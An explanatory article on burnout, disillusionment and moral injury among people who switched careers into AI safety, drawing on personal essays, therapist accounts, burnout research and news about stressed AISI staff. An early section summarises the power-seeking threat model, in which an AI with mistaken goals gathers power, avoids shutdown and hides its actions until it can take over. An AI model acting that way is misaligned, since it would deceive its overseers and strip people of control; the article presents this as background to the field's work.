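# Burnout and disillusionment among people who moved into AI safety from other fields

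## Who moves into AI safety, and what burnout and disillusionment mean

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field is small and young, and many people in it first trained in other fields, such as neuroscience, robotics, philosophy or software. Some of these career changers later wear out, stop believing in the work, or quit. A person can leave because they are exhausted, because they no longer find the work convincing even though they are well rested, or because they feel they took part in something wrong. All of this is usually called burnout, but that term is too broad to distinguish these experiences.

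### The work and the fear behind it

Technical staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, study models' internal workings to learn how they reach decisions, and build monitors and shutdown mechanisms for models that misbehave. Policy staff write standards and auditing rules, advise governments, and help AI companies draft safety policies. Others raise money, run training programmes and do the accounts.

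*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out a version of the argument that draws many people into AI safety. AI companies want systems that can carry out long, complicated plans, because such systems could replace a great deal of paid human work. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they can't reliably control which goals result. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and much harder to reach after a shutdown. So a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to gather power, and to hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. A superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, might succeed in taking power from humans. It could do this without hating anyone, and the guide compares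 the situation to people destroying a habitat without negotiating with the animals in it. Rivalry between companies, and between countries, gives each builder a reason to continue despite the danger.

Safety workers call a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed human abilities their "timelines", and some people's timelines are only a few years long. Some also expect progress to become very fast once AI can do AI research. *Big Picture AI Safety* collects interviews conducted with 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024. One of them, the AI researcher David Krueger, thought it highly plausible that less than a month would separate a world that still looked fairly normal from one with superhuman systems out of control. Together, short timelines and such rapid progress lead to the belief that everyone could die within years.

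Many people in the field don't hold that belief. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted at least part of the takeover story and two explicitly disagreed with it, while some worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. Most shared a concern with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Estimates of that risk also vary enormously, so people doing the same job can disagree widely about what depends on it. Joe Carlsmith, whose report informs much of the guide by 80,000 Hours, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and later raised it above 10%. His reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

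### Routes into the field

Many people first encounter the ideas behind AI safety through effective altruism or the rationalist community, two groups that overlap. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it is a main source of recruits and money for AI safety. The rationalist community is a social and intellectual group centered on the forum LessWrong, where many early arguments about AI risk appeared. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare instead, and a government AI tester or university researcher may have no tie to either group, so findings about effective altruists don't necessarily apply to AI safety workers.

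After a period of self-study, a newcomer who wants to do research usually applies for a fellowship, a temporary and usually paid training or research post that often lasts about three months. MATS, for example, is a large programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Some fellows then get an extension or a grant and work independently for several months, and some go on to a second fellowship. The usual goal is a salaried job at an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, at a nonprofit, or at a government body such as the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. Not everyone goes through all these stages, since organisations can hire accountants and lawyers directly from other industries. Some government posts also require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which a fellowship doesn't provide.

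Nobody has a reliable count of the people working in AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that estimated about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. The analysis listed organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety and estimated the staff of each. This leaves out academics and others who do the same work under a different label, and includes some people at broad institutes who spend little time on it. 80,000 Hours thinks the total is probably too low and guesses that the real number is a few thousand. Fellowships alone should produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, so competition for jobs is stiff.

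Safety staff are also a small minority inside the AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. Most people who resign from an AI company therefore never worked on safety, even if they talk about it when they leave.

### Burnout

The closest thing to an official definition of burnout is in the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and health problems. According to WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), burnout results from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed" and has three parts: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition and advises against applying the term outside work.

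The January 2025 text, which Find-A-Code's *QD85 Burnout* reproduces, slightly changes the third part to a sense of ineffectiveness and lack of accomplishment, so it now depends on how effective people feel. This matters for AI safety because a researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened may work well for years and have very little evidence that the work helped.

The three parts go back to the psychologist Christina Maslach, who began studying burnout in the 1970s and co-wrote the standard questionnaire for it. In *Understanding the burnout experience*, Maslach and Leiter (2016) argue that exhaustion alone is not burnout. In research they describe, people who scored high only on exhaustion, the "overextended", experienced their workplaces very differently from people with all three symptoms. People who were cynical without being exhausted came closer to full burnout. On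 this account, a researcher who works seventy hours a week and still thinks the project is worth doing is overextended rather than burned out. Maslach and Leiter also trace burnout to mismatches between person and job in six areas: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Sleep and a shorter week may help with workload, but they won't close a gap between what an employee believes in and what the employer does.

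WHO's definition restricts burnout to work, which fits AI safety awkwardly. Someone who believes that AI may kill their children still believes it after work, and the definition doesn't cover dread that would follow them into a different job.

Depression and anxiety disorders can look much like burnout. Depression brings low mood or a loss of interest and pleasure, often with exhaustion, poor sleep, guilt and sometimes thoughts of suicide. An anxiety disorder involves persistent fear or worry that interferes with ordinary life. The ICD-11 entry for burnout excludes both, along with adjustment disorder and other stress disorders, and the American Medical Association stresses the need to rule out anxiety, mood and adjustment disorders. Burnout is usually distinguished from depression by being tied to the job, while depression affects a person's whole life.

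Researchers disagree about how distinct burnout is from depression and anxiety. In *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety*, Koutsimani, Montgomery and Georganta (2019) pooled 69 studies of burnout and depression and 36 of burnout and anxiety. Burnout had a correlation of 0.52 with depression and 0.46 with anxiety, which means it shared about 27% of its variation (the correlation squared) with depression and 21% with anxiety. The better studies showed weaker links, and Koutsimani and colleagues concluded that burnout is distinct from both.

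In *Beliefs about burnout*, Bianchi and Schonfeld (2024) argue that treating burnout as a syndrome separate from depression needs more justification than it has had. The description of depression already includes exhaustion, lost motivation and the feeling that one's efforts count for nothing. Maslach and Leiter had replied to an earlier version of this argument that a burnout scale that asks mostly about fatigue will naturally correlate with a depression scale that does the same.

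Bianchi and Schonfeld also doubt that work is the main cause of burnout. They rely on Guthier and colleagues' analysis of 48 studies that followed 26,319 people over time. Job stressors such as workload had only small effects on burnout, and the evidence that burnout predicts later job stress was more solid than the evidence that job stress predicts later burnout. They add that there are no agreed criteria for what counts as a case of burnout. In one study of nearly 7,000 trainee surgeons, the share with burnout ranged from 3% to 91% depending on the definition.

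The argument about burnout and depression is still open, but the spread from 3% to 91% is hard to dismiss. When a safety researcher writes "I burned out", or reports burnout in a questionnaire, as many did in a 2026 survey of people in high-stakes work, we learn how that person understands their own trouble. They could still be depressed, and nobody can determine that from a blog post.

### Disillusionment and moral injury

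Disillusionment, an everyday word rather than a clinical term, means losing the belief that the work, the employer or the field does what one joined it to do. Maslach and Leiter come close to it when they list "loss of idealism" among the early descriptions of cynicism. But burnout researchers treat cynicism as a symptom and measure it with a questionnaire, whereas disillusionment involves a belief that can be true or false. If a researcher concludes that her safety tests never delay a product launch, for example, taking a holiday won't change whether she is right. Burnout and disillusionment can still worsen each other, since tired people may judge their work harshly and pointless work is tiring.

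Moral injury is lasting distress from taking part in, or failing to prevent, something one believes is wrong. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* (2026) traces the term to Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans and used it for the lasting harm that follows when someone in legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues widened the idea to include people's own conduct and wrongs that they witness or learn about. People can experience moral injury without breaking a rule. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (2026) gives the example of health workers who follow their profession's ethical code when rationing treatment in a mass-casualty emergency, but still feel that they violated their own beliefs. Signs of moral injury include guilt, shame, withdrawal from other people and a loss of purpose.

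*Moral injury in clinical and academic medicine* (2026) distinguishes moral injury from moral distress, the unease of knowing the right action and being unable to take it. Under the British Medical Association's definition, distress becomes injury when it lasts long enough to impair a person's functioning or cause longer-term psychological harm.

These concepts come from research on soldiers, medical staff and emergency workers, so applying them to AI safety is an analogy. It is a plausible one, because someone on the safety team of a company they think endangers everybody could easily see themselves as contributing to the danger or failing to prevent it.

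### One resignation letter

Ruth, an invented researcher, left robotics at 31, did a fellowship, lived on a grant for eight months and then joined an AI company, where she tested new models before release. After two years she resigned, writing in her letter that she was worn out, had stopped caring about the job and no longer thought she was any use there.

Burnout is a fair description of Ruth's case if she worked through every launch for two years with no say over the deadlines, but still thinks somebody should test the models. Four months off and a calmer job doing the same tests at a nonprofit might well bring her back.

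Or perhaps she reviewed her record and found eleven reports, three with serious warnings, and no launch that the company had postponed. In that case she is disillusioned, because she has concluded, perhaps correctly, that testing there has no effect on what the company releases. Rest would not change her mind, though a single postponed launch might.

Or her manager asked her to soften a warning, she did, and the company released the model. A year later she still can't forgive herself or him, and she avoids her old colleagues. Moral injury is the better term for this. *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* (2026), which is about hospital clinicians, suggests that such a person may need acknowledgement that a wrong occurred, assurance that the conditions behind it will change, and reasons to trust the institution again, none of which time off provides.

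The letter is the same in all three cases. *We are still in it* (2026) notes that exhaustion and detachment occur in both burnout and moral injury. Ruth might struggle to say which came first. She might also have depression, which is for a clinician who has met her to judge.

There are four competing explanations for distress like hers. The stakes themselves may be exhausting, because it is hard to rest while believing that everyone could die. Working conditions may be the cause, since short contracts, repeated applications and weak management would wear people down in any field. People may learn from the field's culture to measure their worth by their impact and to feel guilty when they stop working. Or they may have concluded, after careful thought, that their work or their employer is failing to achieve its aims.

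## What people say about changing fields

Ruth is invented, but many real career changers have written publicly about leaving other fields for AI safety. They aren't a fair sample of the people who tried. Someone who never found a job has less reason to publish the story, and someone unhappy with an employer may keep quiet until they leave. Journalists would also rather interview a prize-winner than an accountant. Many of the accounts date from soon after the move, some from within weeks, before the person had time to burn out. The accounts are most useful for learning what people gave up to enter the field and what they were afraid of.

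### Giving up a profession

Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, had wanted to become a professor for more than a decade and had spent much of his twenties and thirties working towards it. A year after he quit to do technical AI safety research full time, he described the move as emotionally difficult. He hadn't known whether he could succeed in a completely different field or support his family, and the move was harder still because he had thought of himself as a neuroscientist for so long. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda had suggested the switch earlier, and Shai later wished he had listened.

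Another former neuroscientist replied that switching had been hard for them too. They switched in 2015, when it was also difficult to explain to the people in their life why they were working on AI. Years later, they still hoped to go back to neuroscience if the world gets through the arrival of human-level AI safely.

A physicist named Mike describes the same loss at much greater length in *AI Chased Me from Academia* (2026). In 2023 he read a Twitter thread about Sydney, Microsoft's erratic search chatbot, and concluded that AI would overtake humans. At first he feared mostly for himself. He valued himself for being clever, he loved solving real problems in physics, and he could find no argument that he would get a full career before AI did physics better than he could. He calls what followed a mental health crisis. He watched Nvidia's market value for hints of how long he had left, snapped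 at people who had done nothing wrong, and cried at a sitcom because it might be the last thing of value humans ever made. A therapist had him limit his worrying to one hour a day.

He stayed in physics at that point and took a job at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in an office next door to the man he considers the top living physicist. He spent much of 2024 writing papers about neural networks. He now thinks those papers were no use for AI safety, and academics didn't much like them either. In autumn 2025 he tried to combine his job in Princeton with work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how AI models behave. He had lunch with his heroes every day but thought about ARC instead of listening to them. That December he resigned to work at ARC full time.

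Mike compares leaving physics to breaking up with a girlfriend of sixteen years, but then withdraws the comparison. He writes that physics had never loved him and that he hadn't really left it, because physicists such as John Hopfield had helped to invent neural networks and physicists still counted them as their own. He insisted on a clause in his ARC contract saying he was joining as a physicist. He is now sure he made the right choice, but his essay also invites readers to apply for jobs at ARC, which is a reason to read his positive conclusion with a little caution.

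Jacob Tsimerman's case is more recent and much more public. Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and almost immediately announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) portrays him as someone who loves solving hard problems and, most of all, being the first to solve them. He expected AI to surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he had stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist.

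The mathematician also says he moved because he thinks advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he had waited for years to see whether AI would become as powerful as some researchers claimed, and then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. He still saw himself largely as a mathematician, and he felt a kind of mourning as AI solved the old problems. The reporter who interviewed him for New Scientist adds, in Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me*, that he had not yet found the joy in AI research that he finds in mathematics, but felt compelled to move because the risks were so great. The podcast TOE (2026) billed his departure from academia as temporary.

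The OpenAI plan didn't last. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that in September Tsimerman instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that is hiring dozens of theorists. He used to care a lot about being first, but he told Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that the institute would be thrilled if somebody else solved safe superintelligence before it opened. The first research semester starts in January 2027, so it's too early to know whether he will like the work.

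Shai left a field that continued without him, and his fellow neuroscientist can still imagine going back. Mike and Tsimerman believed that AI was about to take over what they did best, so staying in their field would not have preserved their old identity either. This makes distress among the newest career changers harder to explain. If a former mathematician is miserable after two years in AI safety, part of the misery may be about mathematics rather than the new job.

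Many people may soon change fields. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a post by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues "mentally spiralling" over whether their life's work still matters, and senior researchers leaving for the leading AI companies. According to the post, most mathematicians are worried about their jobs, and some very accomplished ones are joining OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes. A mathematician who moves to an AI company has therefore not necessarily moved into AI safety. The author mainly hopes to persuade such mathematicians not to go.

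### Money, rank and being a beginner

Alex Turner changed direction before he had built a career, but he risked losing his chance of one. Turner's *Swimming Upstream* describes his second year as a doctoral student, when he had a paid research post. He had recently been convinced by arguments about AI risk that he encountered through the rationalist community. After a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to that community, he shared a car with Anna Salamon, one of its leaders. She asked why he was working on molecules if he believed those arguments. He realised that he didn't want to be, and that he would spend another four years doing so unless he made a change.

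Turner's adviser disagreed with him about the importance of safety measures for more advanced AI and seemed unlikely to support a change of topic. If Turner left his adviser, he would give up his pay with no promise of funding after the summer. If no other professor would take him, he might have to abandon the degree, and he had tens of thousands of dollars in loans. He applied for a summer internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which wanted a research proposal and a strong mathematical background. At the time, he had known about the AI safety problem for a few weeks and had not read any results in the field.

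He got the internship and a new adviser. Before committing, he had tried hard to find out whether he was wrong. He imagined that a year had passed and the move had been a terrible mistake, then wrote down why. He also sought out intelligent people who disagreed with him, and he conceded that most graduate students who have this kind of disagreement with an adviser are mistaken and later regret it. *Swimming Upstream* ends before the internship begins, while he is still elated at having got in. He later worked at Google DeepMind, which he has since left.

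In 2024, after eight years in robotics, Alex Irpan transferred to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind. One reason was that he had been on the robotics team longer than his last three managers and wanted a change. He had considered one three years earlier, but then his team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a huge annual puzzle contest whose winners must write the next one, and writing it took up 2022. He also thought capable AI agents would appear in software before they appeared in robots, and he had always cared more about the agents than the hardware.

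Fear played a smaller part in Irpan's move. He once estimated how likely each step of the power-seeking argument was, and got about a 2% chance that AI will wreck everything. He thinks that risk is worth looking at, but he says he shouldn't need to talk about impact to justify the move, because he is interested in the problem of getting agents to choose good actions.

Someone who was staying in robotics pointed out to Irpan that research rewards specialists, and he accepted this as a real argument against leaving. He expected some of his experience to transfer, though, and he had enough of a safety net to be fine if he failed.

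Irpan also keeps some distance from the AI safety community, which he finds worthwhile "in moderation". He has no LessWrong account, and he says he once wanted to support effective altruism but never belonged to the movement. He stresses that believing in the research doesn't mean endorsing the community it came from. He also says his move to AI safety may not be permanent. This is one blog post, written about a month after he switched, so it isn't enough to tell whether people this loosely attached to the job are less likely to burn out.

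A forum user called Prometheus cared a great deal but felt they had arrived too late. They had left the cryptocurrency world because they couldn't stand its hype and grift. They had planned since 2015 to work on AI, and at college they kept a shelf representing their life goals, with AI at the top. But they thought they needed to get established and earn money first. In autumn 2022 they quit a cybersecurity job and took a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to spend a year learning to do safety research. For once they felt content. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and soon "even my mother was talking about AI".

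Prometheus lost the pleasure of working on something vital that almost nobody else had noticed, which they admit was vanity. They also lost a secure living. AI safety organisations told them that each job drew 400 to 700 applications, and Prometheus put the odds of success at 0.25% at best. That figure wrongly assumes every applicant has the same chance, and Prometheus sometimes reached the final interview at large AI companies. But coming close made it harder to stop. They swung between giving up and carrying on no matter what, and they doubted that their old jobs in software and security would survive if AI kept improving.

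Some readers replied that the field is less crowded than it looks from outside, since many important topics have fewer than five people seriously working on them. Others suggested that Prometheus go back to security and protect AI models from theft. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither provides an income during the job search. Competition has since grown. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's.

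People with experience in other fields can still feel like beginners in AI safety. One consultant with more than fourteen years in management and social enterprise took a sabbatical to get into the field, and spent about 40% of it on job applications and work tests. They wrote their posts about the sabbatical for the person they had been three months earlier, who was "uninformed, confused, insecure". Mike, who was good enough at physics for the Institute for Advanced Study, felt much the same on his first visit to ARC in 2023. He could do the mathematics but couldn't explain what his project had to do with AI safety. Whenever ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, explained the connection, Mike understood it, but that understanding faded once Christiano left the room.

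None of these people gives a figure for lost income. Shai and Turner mostly describe the fear of losing it, and Irpan could afford the risk. Prometheus and *An AI Safety Career Switch Postmortem*, by a software developer who retrained in AI policy and whose switch did not work out, come closest to describing the loss itself. Stories like these are probably much more common than published accounts suggest, since most applicants for these posts are presumably rejected.

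### A founder's doubts

Yoshua Bengio changed fields only in a loose sense, since he never left AI research. He helped found deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and in 2023 he began to fear where it was heading. That May, the BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, he denies having said this. He explains that he had built his career and identity around doing something good for humanity and science, and was no longer sure that his research was good for either.

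He had known the argument about AI's dangers for years before it troubled him. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of superhuman AI, and followed the reasoning but, as he puts it, did not digest what it meant for him emotionally. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before they faced the danger. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a couple of months he was impressed. He came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

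Discovering that AI might be dangerous was worse for Yoshua Bengio because of his own research. For more than two years he had been working on a way to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main ability he thought they still lacked. If he succeeded, he might bring the danger closer. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

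Bengio thinks many AI researchers resist his conclusion that AI could be catastrophic because accepting it would mean asking whether their own work has done harm. People want to see themselves as good, and doing so also gives them the energy to work. Researchers who start to suspect that their work is dangerous therefore have a strong motive to push the thought away or find a comforting argument. Bengio says he looked the other way himself. Experiments can't settle the question either, because nobody has any experience of machines more capable than people.

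He adds that scientists and decision-makers mean different things by caution. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume it would happen and prepare for it. A researcher with Fermi's habits could feel that making a fuss about a 10% risk from AI would be irresponsible.

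This may explain how a thoughtful person could ignore a good argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is good. Some researchers dismiss the danger because they have examined the case for it and find it weak. The same motive can also bias people toward believing in the danger, since someone who gave up a professorship to prevent a catastrophe has a personal stake in thinking it likely. Bengio grants much of this and asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

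Bengio's account of resistance applies just as well to losing faith in AI safety. A career changer who begins to suspect that the new work is useless must question their worth again, having already given up a profession the first time they changed their mind. They may put off that conclusion for as long as Bengio put off his, and stay in a job they no longer quite believe in.

Changing his mind does not seem to have brought Bengio relief. He writes that some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away, or go back to how he was before 2023. At the time, he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild.

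### Families and colleagues who don't share the worry

Career changers often have to decide while surrounded by people who think the move is odd. The neuroscientist who switched in 2015 struggled to explain it to anyone, and Turner had to tell an adviser he admired that he disagreed with them about what mattered. This may be getting easier. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes colleagues who only stared incredulously in 2025 but in 2026 also asked what they should do now. Prometheus, however, had been quite happy when nobody was interested.

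Mike was so embarrassed by his fear, which sounded to him like science fiction mixed with petty egotism, that it took him weeks to notice something was wrong and longer to tell anyone. His friends and family dismissed the idea that superintelligent machines would arrive soon, but they took his distress seriously and hugged him. He says that helped, though he still needed a therapist.

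## The view that the stakes themselves exhaust people

One explanation for distress like Ruth's is that her beliefs would exhaust almost anyone who held them. Suppose she thinks that everyone she knows may die within years, and that her work might slightly change the odds. Either belief would be easier to live with without the other. Someone who expects a catastrophe but can do nothing about it may be frightened, but has no reason to feel guilty about taking a weekend off. People whose work matters in an ordinary way can usually stop thinking about it when they go home. Ruth has a reason to be afraid and a reason never to stop working, and she would still have both if she changed jobs.

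The case of the physicist Mike is some evidence for this view. His crisis began in 2023, more than two years before he joined ARC, so short contracts or bad managers in AI safety can't have caused it. But at that point he was afraid mostly for his own career, so his case is better evidence that beliefs about AI can make a person ill than that fear of extinction can.

### From excitement to a lasting emergency

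Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, and Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, describe how this strain develops in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026). Rodriguez had interviewed a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. Greenberg's team had run a small survey that also included people working on animal welfare and on building the effective altruism movement.

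The experience they describe starts pleasantly. Rodriguez felt a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She had learned something important and true, she had a chance to work on a problem that few people took seriously, and she enjoyed the ideas as much as good science fiction. She finds this awkward to admit, but the therapists told her it was common. Greenberg isn't surprised, because people in many areas of life are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, which can also give them a purpose and a community.

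Rodriguez calls the result a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". People keep remembering that humanity is under threat, so they never quite stop feeling alarmed. They become hypervigilant, which means they are constantly alert to danger and find it hard to rest. They check news sites and X compulsively and feel that they can't slow down. Greenberg explains that hypervigilance prepares a person for drastic action but is unhealthy as a permanent state and can even upset digestion. In AI safety there is rarely any drastic action to take. For example, a researcher may read an alarming post late at night when the most useful response is to finish a paper due months later.

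Repeatedly checking AI news keeps worried people alarmed. When a company releases an impressive model, or someone argues that timelines are shorter than most people think, they go looking for more news. Rodriguez suggests that watching a danger approach can feel safer than looking away. Greenberg compares this to a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Facing a fear repeatedly usually weakens it, but this friend constantly checks the weather reports and cancels if the forecast is doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively. Someone who reads every AI story and gets through the week may likewise come to feel that the reading got them through it.

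Rodriguez acknowledges a weakness in this comparison, since flying is safe and existential risks may be a real danger. She answers that following every update does nothing to reduce the danger. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, people who check an article learn of no new danger and are only reminded of one they already knew about. I expect this holds for most readers, but some people in AI safety have to keep following what frightens them. A policy adviser can't ignore a new bill, and a tester needs to know what the latest models can do.

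Rest also becomes hard to justify. One survey respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", because the world's need is effectively unlimited. Suppose Ruth thinks her career has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing human extinction. Multiplying that chance by the roughly eight billion people alive gives her career an expected value of 800,000 lives saved, or ten for each of its 80,000 working hours. By that estimate, taking a four-hour afternoon off means forty fewer lives saved in expectation.

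This calculation wrongly assumes that Ruth achieves as much in a tired hour as in a rested one. Greenberg points out that athletes who care only about winning the Olympics still take days off, because anyone who trains flat out all the time gets injured. But Ruth can accept that some rest is useful and still feel guilty whenever she sits down, because she can always suspect that this evening's rest is more than she needs.

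The therapists say the chronic stress often becomes burnout as people stay longer, sometimes in a cycle of sprinting, neglecting their own needs and crashing. One respondent had swung from working frantically to being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Rodriguez recognises the cycle in herself and traces part of it to a feeling that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference, which she calls a bit of a saviour complex. She thinks it is more accurate to see her part as modest, and that a few extra hours this week won't decide whether things go well.

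This course is plausible, but nobody followed the same people through the whole of it. Therapists mostly meet people who are struggling, so they would see few of those who felt the early excitement and then settled into a normal job. Temperament matters too. Greenberg says he is a lifelong worrier who used to find it hard to enjoy weekends. He expects topics like AI to cause high rates of worry even in people who aren't like him, but some who become hypervigilant about AI would probably have become hypervigilant about something else.

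### Lack of hope instead of overwork

Kat Woods, who writes about AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* that burnout and depression in the field mostly come from a lack of hope rather than from overwork. She says people are working on something they don't expect to succeed, and they expect to die if it fails.

Ruth's numbers show how this could happen. An expected value of 800,000 lives makes her career look like one of the best things anyone could do with their time, but about 9,999 of every 10,000 people with her chance of success would fail. Even if the roughly 1,100 people in the field each had the same independent chance, the probability that any of them would succeed is only about 10%. Ruth should therefore expect to work for decades without ever getting the result that justified the effort, whereas a surgeon who loses some patients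 sees others recover. Woods says that humans did not evolve to be motivated by expected value calculations, and that people commonly find it dispiriting to have a long shot at something valuable.

If Woods is right, rest won't help much. She knows many people who took weeks or months off and still had exactly the same problem afterwards, because overwork hadn't caused it. She also doubts that exercise, meditation or medication would fix it. She recommends first working out how likely the work is to help. If someone rationally concludes that it is too unlikely, she thinks they should stop doing it and that the bad feeling was a useful signal.

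Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, as Woods acknowledges. She suggests asking whether one feels hopeless about most plans or only about AI safety, since hopelessness about most plans is probably a symptom. She also suggests that someone who has thought for years that AI safety was unlikely to succeed, and was fine for most of that time, look for another cause of their distress. Both suggestions are sensible, but a depressed person may misremember how hopeful they used to be.

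Woods relies on people she knows and gives no numbers. Friends who took a month off and felt better would have had less reason to discuss it with her. Greenberg's survey also gives some reason to doubt her, because far fewer people reported hopelessness or depression than trouble switching off from work. But his team surveyed people still working on these problems, so it would have missed anyone who had lost hope and left. The same person could also fit both accounts at different times. The therapists told Rodriguez that some people start to feel powerless, or even nihilistic, as they realise the problem is harder than they thought.

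### Patterns among one therapist's clients

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety, describes several problems he considers specific to this group. He gives an example of each, changing the details so that nobody can recognise the person.

Alex is an engineer at a startup trying to slow or stop ageing. He believes AI will either destroy humanity or create a utopia in which ageing is no longer a problem, so he decides that his job is meaningless and quits. He also wonders whether he should bother to invest, exercise or floss. Ivanov sees this as a more severe form of the old fear that life has no meaning.

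Bella was anxious before she heard about AI safety. Now she can't find out whether she has one year or five, and she worries that AI will improve so fast that nobody will understand what is going on. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious, because even her therapist doesn't understand her. Greenberg explains why treating the fear this way tends to fail. A standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is to list the evidence for and against a worrying thought. It works well on the thought that a friend who hasn't texted back must dislike you. But a person who has already studied the evidence on AI and found it alarming will be just as alarmed after the exercise.

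AI safety has become an identity for Chang, who studies the internal workings of AI models at an AI company. He follows AI safety commentators on Twitter, spends hours on LessWrong and has a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. He lives far from the cities where most AI safety people work. When he talked about his work at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives were a little curious but didn't care much, and he felt they didn't get it.

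Dmitry is an undergraduate who is always working on AI safety or thinking about it. He has never worked so hard before. When he burns out, he doesn't recognise it, and then becomes depressed because he can't work on AI safety.

Ezra recently graduated after doing research on transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Everyone in the field seems so talented that he can hardly bring himself to apply for anything. When he does, every organisation rejects him. He takes a job outside AI safety to pay his bills, and it makes him sad.

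Francesca, a computer scientist at a university, finds the arguments for existential risk solid. But many of the leading scientists she looks to for guidance aren't very worried, and some think people who are worried are weirdos. This pressure sometimes makes her wonder whether the problem is serious.

Alex and Bella best fit the view that the stakes exhaust people, and neither of them has a job in AI safety. Chang and Dmitry have let one activity push out everything else, which also happens to startup founders and doctoral students who don't fear extinction. Ezra's main trouble is the job market. His belief that AI safety is the most important field presumably makes the rejections hurt more, but being turned down everywhere would have given him a bad year in any field. So even among the problems that Ivanov thinks are peculiar to AI safety, the stakes are often mixed with more ordinary problems.

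### Doubt, and decisions about children

Rodriguez describes why doubts like Francesca's often don't comfort people, even though they mean that everyone could be fine. A person can believe that their work has incredibly high stakes and also that they may be wrong about AI and wasting their career. They will regret the evenings they took off if the danger is real, and may regret leaving neuroscience or giving up a secure income if it isn't. Working harder helps with the first regret but makes the second worse. A career changer also can't fully enjoy good news, because evidence that AI is less dangerous is also evidence that they needn't have changed careers.

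Uncertainty about timelines makes ordinary decisions difficult too. Rodriguez says that some people have to decide whether to have a child in the next few years, wait, or not have one at all, because those years may be the most important of their careers. A 34-year-old who waits until this period is over may no longer be able to have a child if it lasts ten years. Some may also fear that a child born now would not live to grow up.

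Rodriguez chose to have a child. She says she had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80-hour weeks, or it would have kept telling her she was a bad person. The therapists' patients also struggle to decide where to live, how much to donate and whether to save for retirement. A 30-year-old who expects either extinction or enormous wealth within a decade has little reason to pay into a pension, but will badly need one if the forecast is wrong.

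### Reports from AISI and the AI companies

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several people at AISI, the British government's testing body, had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. According to SBS News, a South Korean outlet that relayed the report, sources described low morale and burnout. They attributed these to tight schedules for testing models before release and to worry about how fast AI was spreading and improving. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, adds that four other people mentioned the deadlines.

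A former AISI researcher said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed because models could now find flaws in code that people had missed and generate viruses that don't occur in nature. The researcher described constantly worrying about whether anything could stop this, and whether they were watching the world burn.

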